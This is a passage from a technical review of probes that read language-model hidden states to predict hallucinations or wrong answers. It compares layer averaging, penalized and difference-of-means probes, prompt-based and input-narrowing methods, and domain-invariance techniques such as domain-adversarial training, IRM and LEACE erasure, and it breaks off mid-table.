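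Choosing the layer that most strongly controls the model's verdict does not always give the best probe for predicting whether that verdict is right. Campos and colleagues measured this control by copying those six dimensions from one prompt's hidden state into another's and checking whether the verdict changed to match. At layers 17 to 21 of gpt-oss, it did so 91% to 95% of the time, but probes on the same dimensions scored only 0.52 to 0.58 in new languages. At layers 11 and 13, the verdict changed to match 54% to 64% of the time, and the probes scored 0.56 to 0.68.

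### HalluTracer: averaging over every layer

A developer can also avoid the choice by using all the layers. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, do this with one probe per layer at the last prompt token:

1. At each layer, train a logistic regression on the output of every attention head (one of the parallel units that bring in information from earlier tokens). Keep the head with the highest AUROC on the training data.
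2. Repeat this on three random resamples of the training data and average the resulting logits. A logit is the value of w·h + b before the sigmoid. This gives one score, L_l, for each layer l.
3. Average the scores over all m layers with equal weights:

L̄ = (1/m) × (L_0 + L_1 + … + L_(m−1))

4. Fit a one-variable logistic regression that turns L̄ into a probability.

To study the choice of layers and weights, the researchers used six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and three benchmarks of true and false statements, which makes 18 conditions. Guo and colleagues compared the average with the single layer that best separated the two classes on the training data, and with a weighted sum of the same layer scores. The mean AUROC scores over the six models are:

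| Benchmark | Selected single layer | Equal weights | Fitted Fisher weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval2 | 0.8133 | 0.8313 | 0.8306 |
| TrueFalse | 0.9671 | 0.9750 | 0.9746 |
| HELM | 0.8444 | 0.8845 | 0.8833 |
| All 18 conditions | 0.8749 | 0.8969 | 0.8962 |

The average beat the selected layer in every condition, by 0.006 to 0.052. Even with the weights fixed, AUROC rose in nine conditions as the number of evenly spaced layers went from two to eight, and using all layers did at least as well as using eight. The selected layer was also unstable. For Qwen2.5-7B on HELM, it was different for each of the five training folds.

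Averaging scores across layers can help because it reduces the errors that are independent at each layer. As a made-up example, suppose the mean scores of true and false statements differ by 1 at every layer. Each score also has a normally distributed error with variance 0.5 that all layers share, and another with variance 0.5 that is independent at each layer. A single layer then has an AUROC of 0.76. Averaging 32 layers reduces the independent variance to 0.5/32 and raises AUROC to 0.84. Adding more layers would barely improve this, because the shared error remains.

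When the domain changes, the shared error is probably the larger problem. If every layer's probe has learned that long answers tend to be correct in the source data, averaging the layers doesn't remove the reliance on length.

### Why fitted weights cost data

Fisher weights combine the layer scores linearly to make the gap between two groups' means as large as possible relative to the spread within the groups. The weights are Σ⁻¹d, where d lists the gap at each layer and Σ is the covariance matrix of the layer scores. They tend to be larger for layers with large gaps, and they adjust for errors that layers share.

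Calculating these weights requires estimating the covariance matrix Σ from labelled examples, which equal weights don't require. For m layers, Σ contains m variances and m(m − 1)/2 covariances, for a total of m(m + 1)/2 values to estimate. That is 528 values for 32 layers and 2,080 for the 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B.

Guo and colleagues fitted the Fisher score's weights on one sixteenth of the training data while keeping the layer probes unchanged. The Fisher score was then 0.002 to 0.092 below the equal-weight average in every condition. Shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariances toward a simpler pattern, kept the shortfall within 0.006, but this is a best case because the researchers chose its strength using the held-out scores. Even with all the training data, shrinkage tuned in the same way gained only 0.002 on average over equal weights. Better weights can add little because the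 layer scores largely repeat one another.

### What HalluTracer doesn't test

All of these tests use five-fold splits within a dataset, so they don't show whether averaging helps on a new domain. Three of the four benchmarks also use statement probes.

The single-layer baseline is also weaker than an ordinary probe. It reads one attention head, which is 128 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, whereas an ordinary probe reads the full hidden state of 4,096. The average combines 32 heads, so part of its lead may come from having more information rather than from using different depths. When Guo and colleagues averaged probes on full hidden states instead, AUROC on HELM rose by another 0.018 to 0.023 in five models. They don't report results for a probe on a single layer's full hidden state.

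The fourth benchmark, TruthfulQA, does concern the model's coming answers. Each model answered the questions after HalluTracer had computed its score, and GPT-5.4 marked any answer with a factual error as false. The strongest competitor on all six models was SIVR-PD, a method with learned multi-layer aggregation that the researchers adapted to work before the answer. The AUROC scores are:

| Model | HalluTracer (standard deviation over folds) | SIVR-PD |
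|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.754 (0.013) | 0.737 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.797 (0.039) | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.810 (0.026) | 0.813 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.734 (0.030) | 0.697 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.740 (0.026) | 0.728 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.712 (0.044) | 0.697 |

HalluTracer wins on five models, but three of those leads are smaller than the standard deviation across folds. The result supports equal weights as a simple alternative to learned aggregation. It doesn't show that combining layers works better than using one, because Guo and colleagues give no single-layer comparison for TruthfulQA.

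### Combining layers on a new dataset

The most useful test of how well combined layers transfer is in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025). Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues trained a small transformer that takes the hidden states from all layers at the end of an answer and learns how much attention to give each. They tested it on 20 pairs of training and test datasets drawn from two trivia collections and three sets of simple factual questions. Averaged over five models, its AUROC was 3.9% higher than that of a logistic regression on the last layer, and 1.4% higher than that of a probe on the single layer chosen using validation data from the training dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe on the single layer did better than the combination.

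They also tested two ways of combining separate single-layer probes without further training. A majority vote over all layers did worse than the source-validated layer for three of the five models. Using the most confident probe for each answer worked better, scoring 0.7% below the learned combination on average. The vote is a poor proxy for HalluTracer's average because it gives a barely positive probe the same weight as a very confident one.

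These percentages can make transfer sound better than it was. For Llama 7B, the learned combination scored 0.820 on TriviaQA but only 0.574 when trained on TriviaQA and tested on questions about cities. A simpler network of similar size, which compresses each layer's hidden state and joins the results, reached 0.568 on the same transfer test. The 0.006 gap between the two is smaller than the variation between training runs.

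*ICR Probe* (2025) reports stronger transfer for a detector that tracks how the hidden state changes from layer to layer. The detector kept an AUROC of at least 0.66 on every unseen dataset and beat two detectors based on hidden states. But it uses different features as well as more layers, so we can't attribute the gain to combining layers. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that both linear probes and more elaborate detectors performed close to chance on other datasets when their layers were chosen on the hallucination benchmark RAGTruth.

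No published experiment appears to have tested multi-layer averaging for pre-generation probes on a held-out dataset. A developer who has already stored every layer's hidden states could test it with little extra compute by comparing the average with a full-state probe at the layer chosen on source validation data.

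## Does a simpler probe, or a narrower set of features, transfer better?

Simpler probes have no consistent advantage on new domains. Difference-of-means probes do better than more flexible ones in some transfer tests and worse in others, usually by a few points. Changing the probe's input has produced much larger gains, up to 0.2 in AUROC. But most methods that do this only work once the model has finished its answer, and some of the gains are smaller when measured against a fairer baseline.

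### Many probes fit the same labels

Without a penalty, a probe with more weights than training examples can usually fit its labels in many ways. Mishra and colleagues' medical probe for Llama 3 8B, for example, has 4,096 weights and an intercept but only 800 training prompts. Fixing the score of every training prompt still leaves 3,297 dimensions along which the weights and intercept can vary.

Probes that agree on every training prompt can disagree on a new domain. Suppose the hidden states of the training prompts don't vary along some direction u. Adding a multiple of u to the probe's weights then shifts every training score by the same amount, which the intercept can cancel. If the hidden states in the target domain do vary along u, the same change can alter how the probe ranks the target questions.

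With an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss, the best solution has no weight along u, because any weight there would increase the penalty without improving the fit. The probe can still put weight on any of the directions in which the training data do vary, and how much it puts on each depends on the strength of the penalty.

### From logistic regression to the difference of means

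Take the same logistic loss as before and add (λ/2)‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to w is zero, which gives

λw = average of (y − p)h

1. As λ grows, w shrinks toward zero, so every prediction p approaches the same value, sigmoid(b).
2. The derivative with respect to b is also zero, so the average prediction equals the share of positive labels, π. Every p therefore approaches π.
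3. Replacing p with π gives λw ≈ π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean hidden states of the two classes.

The factor π(1 − π), which is ¼ for balanced classes, affects only the length of w, so the direction approaches the difference of means at any base rate. Class balance does affect the direction if the probe has no intercept or the software penalizes the intercept too, because p then stays at 0.5 instead of moving to π. Pre-generation probes rarely have balanced classes, so it is worth checking how the software handles the intercept.

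A heavily penalized logistic probe thus ranks questions almost exactly as a difference-of-means probe does, although its probabilities all lie near the base rate. Many developers first divide each input by its standard deviation. As the penalty grows, the probe then approaches a slightly different direction, in which each entry of μ₁ − μ₀ is divided by that input's variance.

A weak penalty has the opposite effect. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best direction for the source is Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), the same formula that gave the Fisher weights for combining layers. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides the difference between the class means by the variance along each principal direction, so directions in which the data barely vary get large weights if the classes differ consistently there. The penalty roughly adds a constant to each variance before the division,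 which stops directions with very small variance from dominating.

A made-up example with two inputs shows the effect on transfer. Along input A, the class means differ by 2 and the standard deviation is 2. Along input B, the means differ by only 0.2, but the standard deviation is 0.05. The AUROC scores are:

| Probe | Source | Target where B is uninformative | Target where A is uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
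| Difference of means | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) | Above 0.99 | 0.57 | Above 0.99 |

The simpler probe transfers better only if the signal the domains share lies along high-variance directions, which is not mathematically guaranteed.

An L1 penalty uses the sum of the absolute values of the weights instead and sets most weights to zero. The probe then uses few neurons, but a useful direction may be spread over thousands. When two neurons carry the same information, the penalty tends to keep one, and a small change in the training data can change which one it keeps. Vaddi and Vaddi's sparse classifiers transferred poorly, but they also used different inputs from an ordinary probe, so their result is weak evidence about the penalty.

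### Training accuracy is no guide to the penalty

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) show in *Decodability is Not Causality* how much the penalty can change a probe without affecting its fit. They fitted logistic-regression probes to hidden states of Gemma 2 9B at the end of prompts containing true or false statements. They then broke down each probe's direction with a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses a hidden state as a sum of a few "features" from a long list.

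Training accuracy stayed between 0.980 and 1.000 with no penalty and at all three penalty strengths, but the probe's top features changed almost completely under the strongest penalty. The overlap ratios in the paper imply that the weakest penalty kept about 23 of the unpenalized probe's top 30 features, while penalties 10 and 100 times stronger kept 18 and 4.

This comparison doesn't include scores on a held-out domain, so it doesn't show which of the four probes would transfer best. It does show that a developer can't choose the penalty by training accuracy. Leaving out each source dataset in turn, as for the choice of layer, is a more relevant test. The penalties tested should include some strong enough to bring the logistic probe close to the difference of means. When Mishra and colleagues changed the writing style, the difference of means lost less performance than a logistic probe with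 one fixed penalty.

### The prompt can matter more than the classifier

A neural network probe can learn curved boundaries, which might capture a relation that a single direction misses, or might fit quirks of the source data. *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compares a small neural network with a difference-of-means probe. It also tests PRISM, a change of prompt that puts each claim inside a question such as "Does the statement '[statement]' accurately reflect the truth?" The probe reads the hidden state at the end of the question.

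These are statement probes for Llama 2 7B Chat. For the first row below, the researchers trained on one of six topics, such as cities or animals, and tested on the others. For the remaining rows, they trained on plain affirmative statements and tested on other grammatical forms. The scores are accuracies, and guessing gives 0.5:

| Test data | Difference of means | Neural network | Difference of means with PRISM | Neural network with PRISM |
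|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other topics | 0.557 | 0.656 | 0.752 | 0.774 |
| Negated statements | 0.495 | 0.486 | 0.555 | 0.735 |
| Statements joined by "and" | 0.494 | 0.520 | 0.809 | 0.753 |
| Statements joined by "or" | 0.501 | 0.503 | 0.558 | 0.533 |

With the added question, the neural network is far better on negations, but the simpler probe is better on compound statements. On new topics, the network's lead shrinks from 0.10 to 0.02.

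Some of the network's original lead may come from a badly placed threshold, because the difference-of-means classifier, as the paper describes it, has no intercept. But the lead also shrinks in AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. On the model's own answers to TruthfulQA questions, under the strictest grading, the network scored 0.665 and the difference-of-means classifier 0.528 without the added question. With it, they scored 0.725 and 0.711. Zhang and colleagues trained on the first fifth of the questions, which the dataset orders by category, and tested on the rest.

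The neural network's advantage is even smaller in answer-side results from a wider set of datasets. In *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on one of six datasets at a time and tested them on the other five. Across four models, the network's average AUROC was 0.007 to 0.015 higher than the difference-of-means probe's, and both scored below 0.58. Azizian and colleagues' mixture of neural networks transferred no better than a single linear probe. A developer therefore has little reason to expect a large gain from choosing one kind of classifier over the other.

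PRISM probably works because the question makes the model form a judgment at the position the probe reads. When Zhang and colleagues added a question, the average cosine similarity between two topics' difference-of-means directions rose from 0.46 to 0.79. A probe that reads this judgment may follow the model's opinion instead of the truth. Zhang and colleagues also compared the probe with the model's direct reply, taking whichever of "Yes" and "No" was more probable, and that reply was right 62% of the time. But in Villuri and colleagues' models, the probabilities of these replies could rank statements well even when the model said yes to everything, so a better cutoff might bring the direct reply's accuracy closer to the probe's.

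The question used with PRISM was chosen using labels from all six topics, so the results aren't strictly zero-shot. This probably matters little, because with the difference-of-means probe, all ten candidate questions raised accuracy on new topics to at least 0.693, and the average was 0.730.

The published version needs a claim to judge. A pre-generation version could ask the model whether it can answer the user's question, then read the model's state at the end of that request, but these experiments don't test it.

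### Adding the model's own confidence

Token probabilities mean the same thing in every domain, but a direction in the hidden states may not. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (Ha and Vo, 2025) therefore adds "data-agnostic" inputs to a probe. For multiple-choice questions, the five added inputs are the probabilities of the four options, sorted from highest to lowest, and their entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. For short answers, the four added inputs are the average and maximum over tokens of the negative log probability and of the entropy.

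The answer-side probe is a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) that uses 4,096 numbers from a middle layer of Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B at the last answer token. Ha and Vo trained it on one or two datasets and tested it on another with the same answer format. The extra inputs raised AUROC in 32 of 36 cases, by an average of 0.049 on short answers and 0.015 on multiple choice. The largest gain with a single training dataset was from 0.669 to 0.782, for a Llama probe trained on SQuAD's reading-comprehension questions and tested on TriviaQA. All four decreases involved Llama and SWAG, a commonsense dataset.

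A probe can make little use of a few useful inputs when it also receives thousands of others. When the researchers kept only the 300 hidden-state values that correlated best with the training labels, the extra inputs contributed far more to the predictions. For Mistral on MMLU exam questions, the average contribution of each extra input was 0.018 to 0.052 with 300 hidden-state values, compared with 0.001 to 0.003 with the 20,480 values from five layers.

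The combined probe was not compared with a classifier that reads only the extra inputs. In Stacey and colleagues' experiments on short answers, the model's probability for its own answer beat nearly every transferred probe, so the hidden states in the combined probe could be adding little to its score, or even lowering it.

Most of these inputs are available only after the model has generated its answer. The exception is multiple choice, where the model computes the probabilities of the four options at the last prompt token. For other questions, a pre-generation probe could use the entropy of the first output token, although this is a weaker signal when many answers start with the same word.

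### Removing the question from the answer

Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, take the opposite approach and remove information. Their method, QAOD, starts from the hidden state at the end of the question, h_Q, and the one at the end of the answer, h_A. It subtracts the part of h_A that points along h_Q:

v = h_A − [(h_A·h_Q)/(h_Q·h_Q)] h_Q

For example, if h_Q is (2, 0) and h_A is (3, 4), v is (0, 4). The idea is that the question's direction mostly reflects the topic, so the remainder should depend less on the domain. QAOD then selects informative but dissimilar layers and the most useful neurons within them, and trains a small neural network on the result.

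The researchers trained on a mixture of TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions (real search queries) and tested zero-shot on BioASQ's biomedical questions. Across four models, QAOD scored 0.722 to 0.775. The strongest answer-side baseline, a neural network trained on the unmodified answer state, scored 0.553 to 0.636. The largest gain was 0.21, for Qwen3-14B.

Much of that gain comes from the selection of layers and neurons, not from the subtraction. With the same selection procedure throughout, the AUROC scores on BioASQ were:

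| Input | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Available before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.661 | 0.724 | No |
| Question | 0.711 | 0.730 | Yes |
| Question and answer | 0.699 | 0.761 | No |
| Answer minus a random direction | 0.642 | 0.726 | No |
| Answer minus the question's direction (QAOD) | 0.767 | 0.775 | No |

The subtraction adds 0.106 for the smaller model and 0.052 for the larger one compared with the answer alone. It adds 0.068 and 0.014, respectively, compared with the question and answer together.

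The random direction is a weak control. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any hidden state, so subtracting it changes almost nothing. Subtracting the direction of a different question would be a better test, because all hidden states at a layer tend to share a large common component. If that worked equally well, QAOD's benefit would come from removing the common component rather than from comparing an answer with its own question.

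The question row is the most relevant to pre-generation probes. Its scores on a new subject with no target data are 0.711 and 0.730 for the two models, both higher than in the answer row. A simpler question-only baseline in the same study scored 0.585 and 0.661. Narrowing the inputs may therefore also help before generation, but the two methods may differ in other ways, and one target dataset is little evidence.

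Yao and colleagues also show that choosing a probe's inputs by in-domain score can lead to worse transfer. A version of QAOD that keeps the question's features alongside v had the best in-domain score in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, but it did worse than v alone for all four models when transferred to BioASQ.

### Tracking changes across layers or across a conversation

Two other methods replace the hidden state with measurements of how the model's computation changes. *ICR Probe* looks at each token's update from one layer to the next:

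1. Measure how much attention the token pays to each token in the context.
2. Measure how far the change in its hidden state points toward each of those tokens' hidden states.
3. Turn both sets of numbers into distributions and compute how much they differ. A small difference suggests that the update mostly copies information from the context, and a large one that the layer added stored knowledge.
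4. Average the result over tokens, which leaves one number per layer.

A small neural network makes its prediction from these few dozen numbers. It was trained on one question-answering dataset and tested on another, in various pairings of four datasets that included TriviaQA and SQuAD. AUROC fell by 8.6% on average on the new dataset, compared with 10.2% for a neural network on hidden states. The calculation can in principle run on the prompt alone, but the published results are for finished answers.

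SpikeScore, a method by Deng and colleagues, requires much more computation. After the model answers, the system asks follow-up questions until the conversation has 20 replies, and a neural network trained on the source dataset scores each reply. The method then measures the sharpest spike in the scores, which is the largest value of |S_(k+1) − 2S_k + S_(k−1)|. Scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3 give 1.1, while a steady rise from 0.3 to 0.4 to 0.5 gives zero. The researchers found larger spikes in conversations that begin with a false answer, as the model contradicts or corrects itself.

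They compared the methods on their six datasets, which cover trivia, commonsense, reading, conversation and mathematics. These are average AUROC scores when each dataset in turn is the only source and the other five are the targets:

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.559 | 0.564 | 0.563 | 0.564 |
| Neural network | 0.569 | 0.576 | 0.571 | 0.579 |
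| Agreement among sampled answers (EigenScore, no training) | 0.646 | 0.696 | 0.664 | 0.694 |
| Neural network with PRISM | 0.695 | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.707 |
| ICR Probe | 0.746 | 0.744 | 0.738 | 0.744 |
| SpikeScore | 0.747 | 0.786 | 0.747 | 0.787 |

PRISM raises the neural network's score by about 0.13 for every model, so its benefit extends beyond simple true and false statements. SpikeScore has the highest average, but a pre-generation system can't use it, and generating its 19 extra replies takes more compute than many ways of checking an answer. Most of its gain comes from the conversation rather than a better probe. When Deng and colleagues replaced the trained network with a measure that needs no training, the method still reached 0.716 to 0.760.

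The ICR Probe's results are hard to reconcile with *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark by a team that includes four of the same researchers. *OpenHalDet* trained and tested detectors within each dataset, which should be easier than transfer. Yet on question answering, the ICR Probe scored only 0.579 to 0.607 for the same four models, while a neural network on hidden states scored 0.740 to 0.810. The datasets overlap only partly, but that is unlikely to explain why the ICR Probe's original transfer scores were more than 0.13 higher. Differences in implementation or grading seem more likely, and the ICR Probe's advantage is uncertain until someone explains the gap.

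PRISM's results are easier to reconcile, because an added question may help a probe transfer without helping it on its own dataset. When Li and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same dataset, PRISM beat the plain neural network on question answering for only one of the four models, by 0.01.

### Six dimensions or the whole hidden state?

Campos and colleagues reduced the input more drastically, testing a probe that reads only the six learned dimensions that control a code model's "Yes" or "No" verdict on a program. Such a restriction could matter because the features a probe weights most heavily often have little influence on the model. Tiwari and colleagues found that only 2 of the 16 features most aligned with the probe were also among the 16 to which the model's answer was most sensitive.

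When the target is whether the verdict is right, restricting the probe to six dimensions improves transfer to a new programming language for Qwen3-Coder-30B but not for gpt-oss-20b. The six-dimensional probe scored 0.728 for Qwen3-Coder, compared with 0.668 for a probe on the full hidden state. For gpt-oss-20b, it scored 0.646, compared with 0.668 for the full probe. Qwen3-Coder's gain came from the choice of dimensions rather than their small number. At the layer where probes on the learned dimensions scored 0.70 to 0.75, probes on six random dimensions scored only 0.48 to 0.61.

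The advantage disappeared when Campos and colleagues predicted whether the program itself passes its tests. They also tried a single direction computed from pairs of passing and failing programs for the same problem. The AUROC scores for probes trained in one language and tested in the same or another language were:

| Signal | Qwen3-Coder: same | Qwen3-Coder: new | gpt-oss: same | gpt-oss: new |
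|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| Full hidden state | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| Six learned dimensions | 0.861 | 0.810 | 0.846 | 0.666 |
| Direction from program pairs | 0.807 | 0.799 | 0.760 | 0.666 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the methods with simpler inputs score lower on the training domain but lose less on transfer, so all three trained methods end up within 0.02 of one another. For gpt-oss, none of the three clearly beats using the model's probability of "Yes", which requires no labelled programs.

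The narrow probe has a more consistent lead in transfer between two Python benchmarks, one of programming puzzles and one of practical tasks. It beat the probe on the full hidden state in seven of eight comparisons, which covered both models, both directions of transfer and both prediction targets. The largest gain was from 0.516 to 0.695. But the narrow probe usually scored close to the model's own confidence, and beat it by more than 0.01 in only two of the eight comparisons. Since the six dimensions control the verdict, the narrow probe may transfer better largely because it recovers that confidence.

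Campos and colleagues also trained a probe on the full hidden state at the end of the programming problem, before the model wrote any code. When the language changed, its AUROC fell from 0.891 to 0.755 for Qwen3-Coder and from 0.720 to 0.669 for gpt-oss. Using the hidden state at the end of the finished program instead raised the AUROC in the new language only to 0.795 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.673 for gpt-oss.

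## Can a probe be trained to ignore which domain a question comes from?

A developer can train a probe to ignore the domain by adding a term to the training loss that penalizes domain information, but whether this helps on a new domain is much less clear. On image and text benchmarks, training with such a penalty has rarely done much better than training without it, and no published experiment appears to have tested one on pre-generation probes. Training these probes to ignore the domain may also make them ignore differences in the model's accuracy between domains, which can help predict correctness.

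The methods aim to stop a probe trained on several datasets from learning to recognize the dataset instead of signs that the model will make an error. They need to know which domain each training question came from, but they use no data from the target domain.

### Domain-adversarial training, step by step

Domain-adversarial training, which Ganin and colleagues introduced in 2016, has three trainable parts. A feature map turns the hidden state h into a shorter vector, for example f = Wh, where the matrix W reduces 2,560 numbers to 64. A label classifier predicts from f whether the model will answer correctly, and a domain classifier predicts from f which dataset the question came from. Training repeats these steps:

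1. Pass a batch of questions from all the source domains through the feature map and both classifiers.
2. Compute the label loss, L_label, and the domain loss, L_domain.
3. Update each classifier to reduce its own loss.
4. Update W to reduce L_label − λL_domain, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The minus sign in the last step makes the training adversarial, because it changes W in the direction that makes the domain classifier worse. Software usually implements this by gradient reversal, which multiplies the domain loss's gradient by −λ before it reaches W. Suppose increasing one entry of W raises the label loss at a rate of 0.2 and the domain loss at a rate of 0.5. With λ = 1, the combined rate is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the update increases the entry even though this raises the label loss. With λ = 0.1, the combined rate is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15, so the update decreases the entry.

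If training succeeds, the domain classifier does no better than chance. With two equally common domains, its loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss can also be high because the classifier is too weak, so a developer should check by training a new one on the final features.

### CORAL, invariant risk minimization and Group DRO

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, replaces the domain classifier with a direct comparison of the features. For two domains A and B, it minimizes

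L_label + λ‖C_A − C_B‖²

where C_A and C_B are the covariance matrices of the features in each domain, and the penalty is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Some versions also match the means.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features on which the same classifier is the best one in every domain. Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, use a common version that multiplies every logit z by a number w and minimizes

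Σ R_e + λ Σ (dR_e/dw)²

where R_e is the average loss in domain e, and the derivative is taken at w = 1. For logistic loss, this derivative is the average of (p − y)z. The penalty is zero if no domain's loss would start to fall when all its logits were stretched or shrunk slightly. The aim is for a given score to mean the same chance of success in every domain.

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the largest of the losses R_e. In practice, training gives more weight to whichever domain currently has the highest loss.

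Some of these objectives don't penalize the dataset shortcut at all. In the earlier example, the model is right on 90% of questions in A and 30% in B, and a useless probe could score every A question 0.9 and every B question 0.3. Within each domain, z is constant and p − y averages zero, so the IRM penalty is zero. CORAL's covariance penalty on the scores is also zero, because the scores don't vary within either domain. Group DRO gives more weight to B, where the loss is 0.61 compared with 0.33 in A, but the higher loss may only mean that B's outcomes are harder to predict. Domain-adversarial training, or CORAL with matched means, would penalize this probe.

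### A linear probe has no features to reshape

IRM and Group DRO work directly on a linear probe's scores. Domain-adversarial training and CORAL normally change the features, but a linear probe on hidden states has frozen features. A developer can add a learned projection, such as W above, to give these methods features to change. If the label classifier is also linear, the result is still a linear probe, but training has pushed its direction away from directions that reveal the domain.

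The other option is to remove those directions before fitting the probe, which is a form of concept erasure. *LEACE* (2023) provides a formula for this that needs no iterative training. In the notation of He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, the erased hidden state is

r(h) = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

where μ is the mean hidden state and Σ is now the covariance matrix. For two domains, the calculation works as follows:

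1. Subtract μ and multiply by Σ^(−1/2), which gives every direction the same variance and removes correlations.
2. Find the direction that joins the two domains' means in these coordinates. P keeps only the part of the state along that direction.
3. Multiply this part by Σ^(1/2) to return to the original coordinates, and subtract it from h.

The two domains then have the same mean, so no linear classifier can predict the domain better than a constant guess on the data used for fitting. This guarantee doesn't cover new data or nonlinear classifiers. Erasing more than the difference in means is also risky. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) found that quadratic erasure methods all backfired in some way, while LEACE reliably made features harder to learn.

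Erasure also removes only the differences between the source domains. With nine sources, their means differ along at most eight directions out of 2,560. A new domain can differ from all nine along any of the remaining directions, which erasure leaves unchanged.

### Why different base rates are a problem

If the features have the same distribution in every domain, any classifier that uses them must predict "correct" equally often in every domain. Let q be that share of predictions. In A, where 90% of answers are correct, the probe must misclassify at least |0.9 − q| of the questions. In B, where 30% are correct, it must misclassify at least |q − 0.3|. The sum is never below 0.6:

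| Share predicted "correct" in both domains | Lowest possible error in A | Lowest possible error in B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

By comparison, always predicting "correct" in A and "wrong" in B gives error rates of 0.1 and 0.3, which sum to 0.4. Even the best probe that satisfies the constraint therefore makes more errors than this rule, which uses only the domain. Real differences in accuracy between domains can be larger. The three models in Yang and colleagues' experiment solved at least 93% of GSM8K but answered at most 4% of SimpleQA correctly, so the error rates of a probe that satisfies the constraint would sum to at least 0.89 on that pair.

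Erasing domain information creates a similar conflict. Suppose a linear score averages m₁ on correctly answered questions and m₀ on the rest, in both domains. Its overall average is 0.9m₁ + 0.1m₀ in A and 0.3m₁ + 0.7m₀ in B, a difference of 0.6(m₁ − m₀). Making the domain averages equal forces m₁ = m₀, so the score no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. A score with equal domain averages can keep some of the signal only if its average among questions with the same outcome differs between domains. He et al. prove this for any two associated binary labels. In their hospital X-rays, chest tubes were strongly associated with collapsed lungs, and erasing information about the tubes made the diagnosis harder to predict.

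Statement probes with balanced data avoid this problem, so a good result from them would not show that the same method works for pre-generation probes.

### Conditioning on the label

One way around the problem is to hide the domain only among questions with the same outcome. Label-conditional domain-adversarial training does this by penalizing features that reveal the domain among correctly answered questions and, separately, among wrongly answered ones. A perfect probe incurs no penalty, because it gives one score to every correct answer and another to every wrong one. He and colleagues changed LEACE in the same way, removing the differences in means within each label group, and recovered most of the lost diagnostic performance on X-rays.

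But pre-generation probes can't predict perfectly if the outcome is partly random, and even the best possible probe can fail the label-conditional test. Suppose a model always answers easy questions correctly and gets 20% of hard ones right. Domain A has 175 easy questions and 25 hard ones, so the model gets 180 of 200 right, or 90%. Domain B has 25 easy and 175 hard, so it gets 60 right, or 30%. A probe that measures difficulty perfectly gives the "easy" score to 97% of the correctly answered questions in A (175 of 180), but to only 42% of those in B (25 of 60). The scores therefore reveal the domain even among correctly answered questions, so the penalty would push the probe away from the best possible predictions.

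IRM's criterion fits this case better, because an "easy" score means a 100% chance of success in both domains and a "hard" score means a 20% chance in both. But as shown above, a probe that only recognizes the dataset can also satisfy it.

### Balancing the data, or asking only for a ranking

A developer can also make the base rates equal before training. If each of the original two domains has 100 questions, this means keeping 10 correct and 10 wrong answers from A, and 30 of each from B. Knowing the domain then doesn't help predict the label, so training doesn't reward the probe for detecting it. However, this discards 120 of the 200 labels. Giving the rarer outcome in each domain more weight keeps all the data, but A's ten wrong answers then have a large influence on the probe. With either method, the probe's probabilities reflect a base rate of 50% and need adjusting for the target domain.

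The 0.6 bound also doesn't apply to ranking within a domain. Suppose a probe gives the 100 questions in each domain different scores from 1 to 100, with every correct answer scoring higher than every wrong one. The scores then have the same distribution in both domains, and AUROC is 1 within each. Domain-adversarial training allows such a probe, though it may not produce one. Separating correct from wrong answers would require a cutoff just above 10 in A and just above 70 in B, so the developer would still need a way to set the cutoff on a new domain.

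This ideal probe has a pooled AUROC of 0.81, the same as the useless probe that detects only the dataset, so you can't use a pooled score to distinguish the best result from the worst.

### Evidence from images and text

Many of these methods come from computer vision. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, a toolkit that compares them using the same tuning procedure. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng et al., 2026) reports that their gains over plain training were inconsistent and often marginal, and that a later benchmark of changes in subgroup proportions found similar results. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) claims state-of-the-art generalization for newer methods in medical imaging, molecular identification and image classification. One of these methods learns to transform images from one domain to another, which is closer to rewriting questions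 in several styles than to penalizing traces of the domain.

Tan and colleagues' own experiments are more relevant to probes, because they use text and deliberately give the sources different base rates. In training, about 20% of the texts from one source had the positive label, compared with 80% from the other. The test used the same two sources with these rates reversed. Each method got 16 random hyperparameter settings, and the researchers ran the best one with five random seeds. The scores are accuracies for the worst-performing group of texts:

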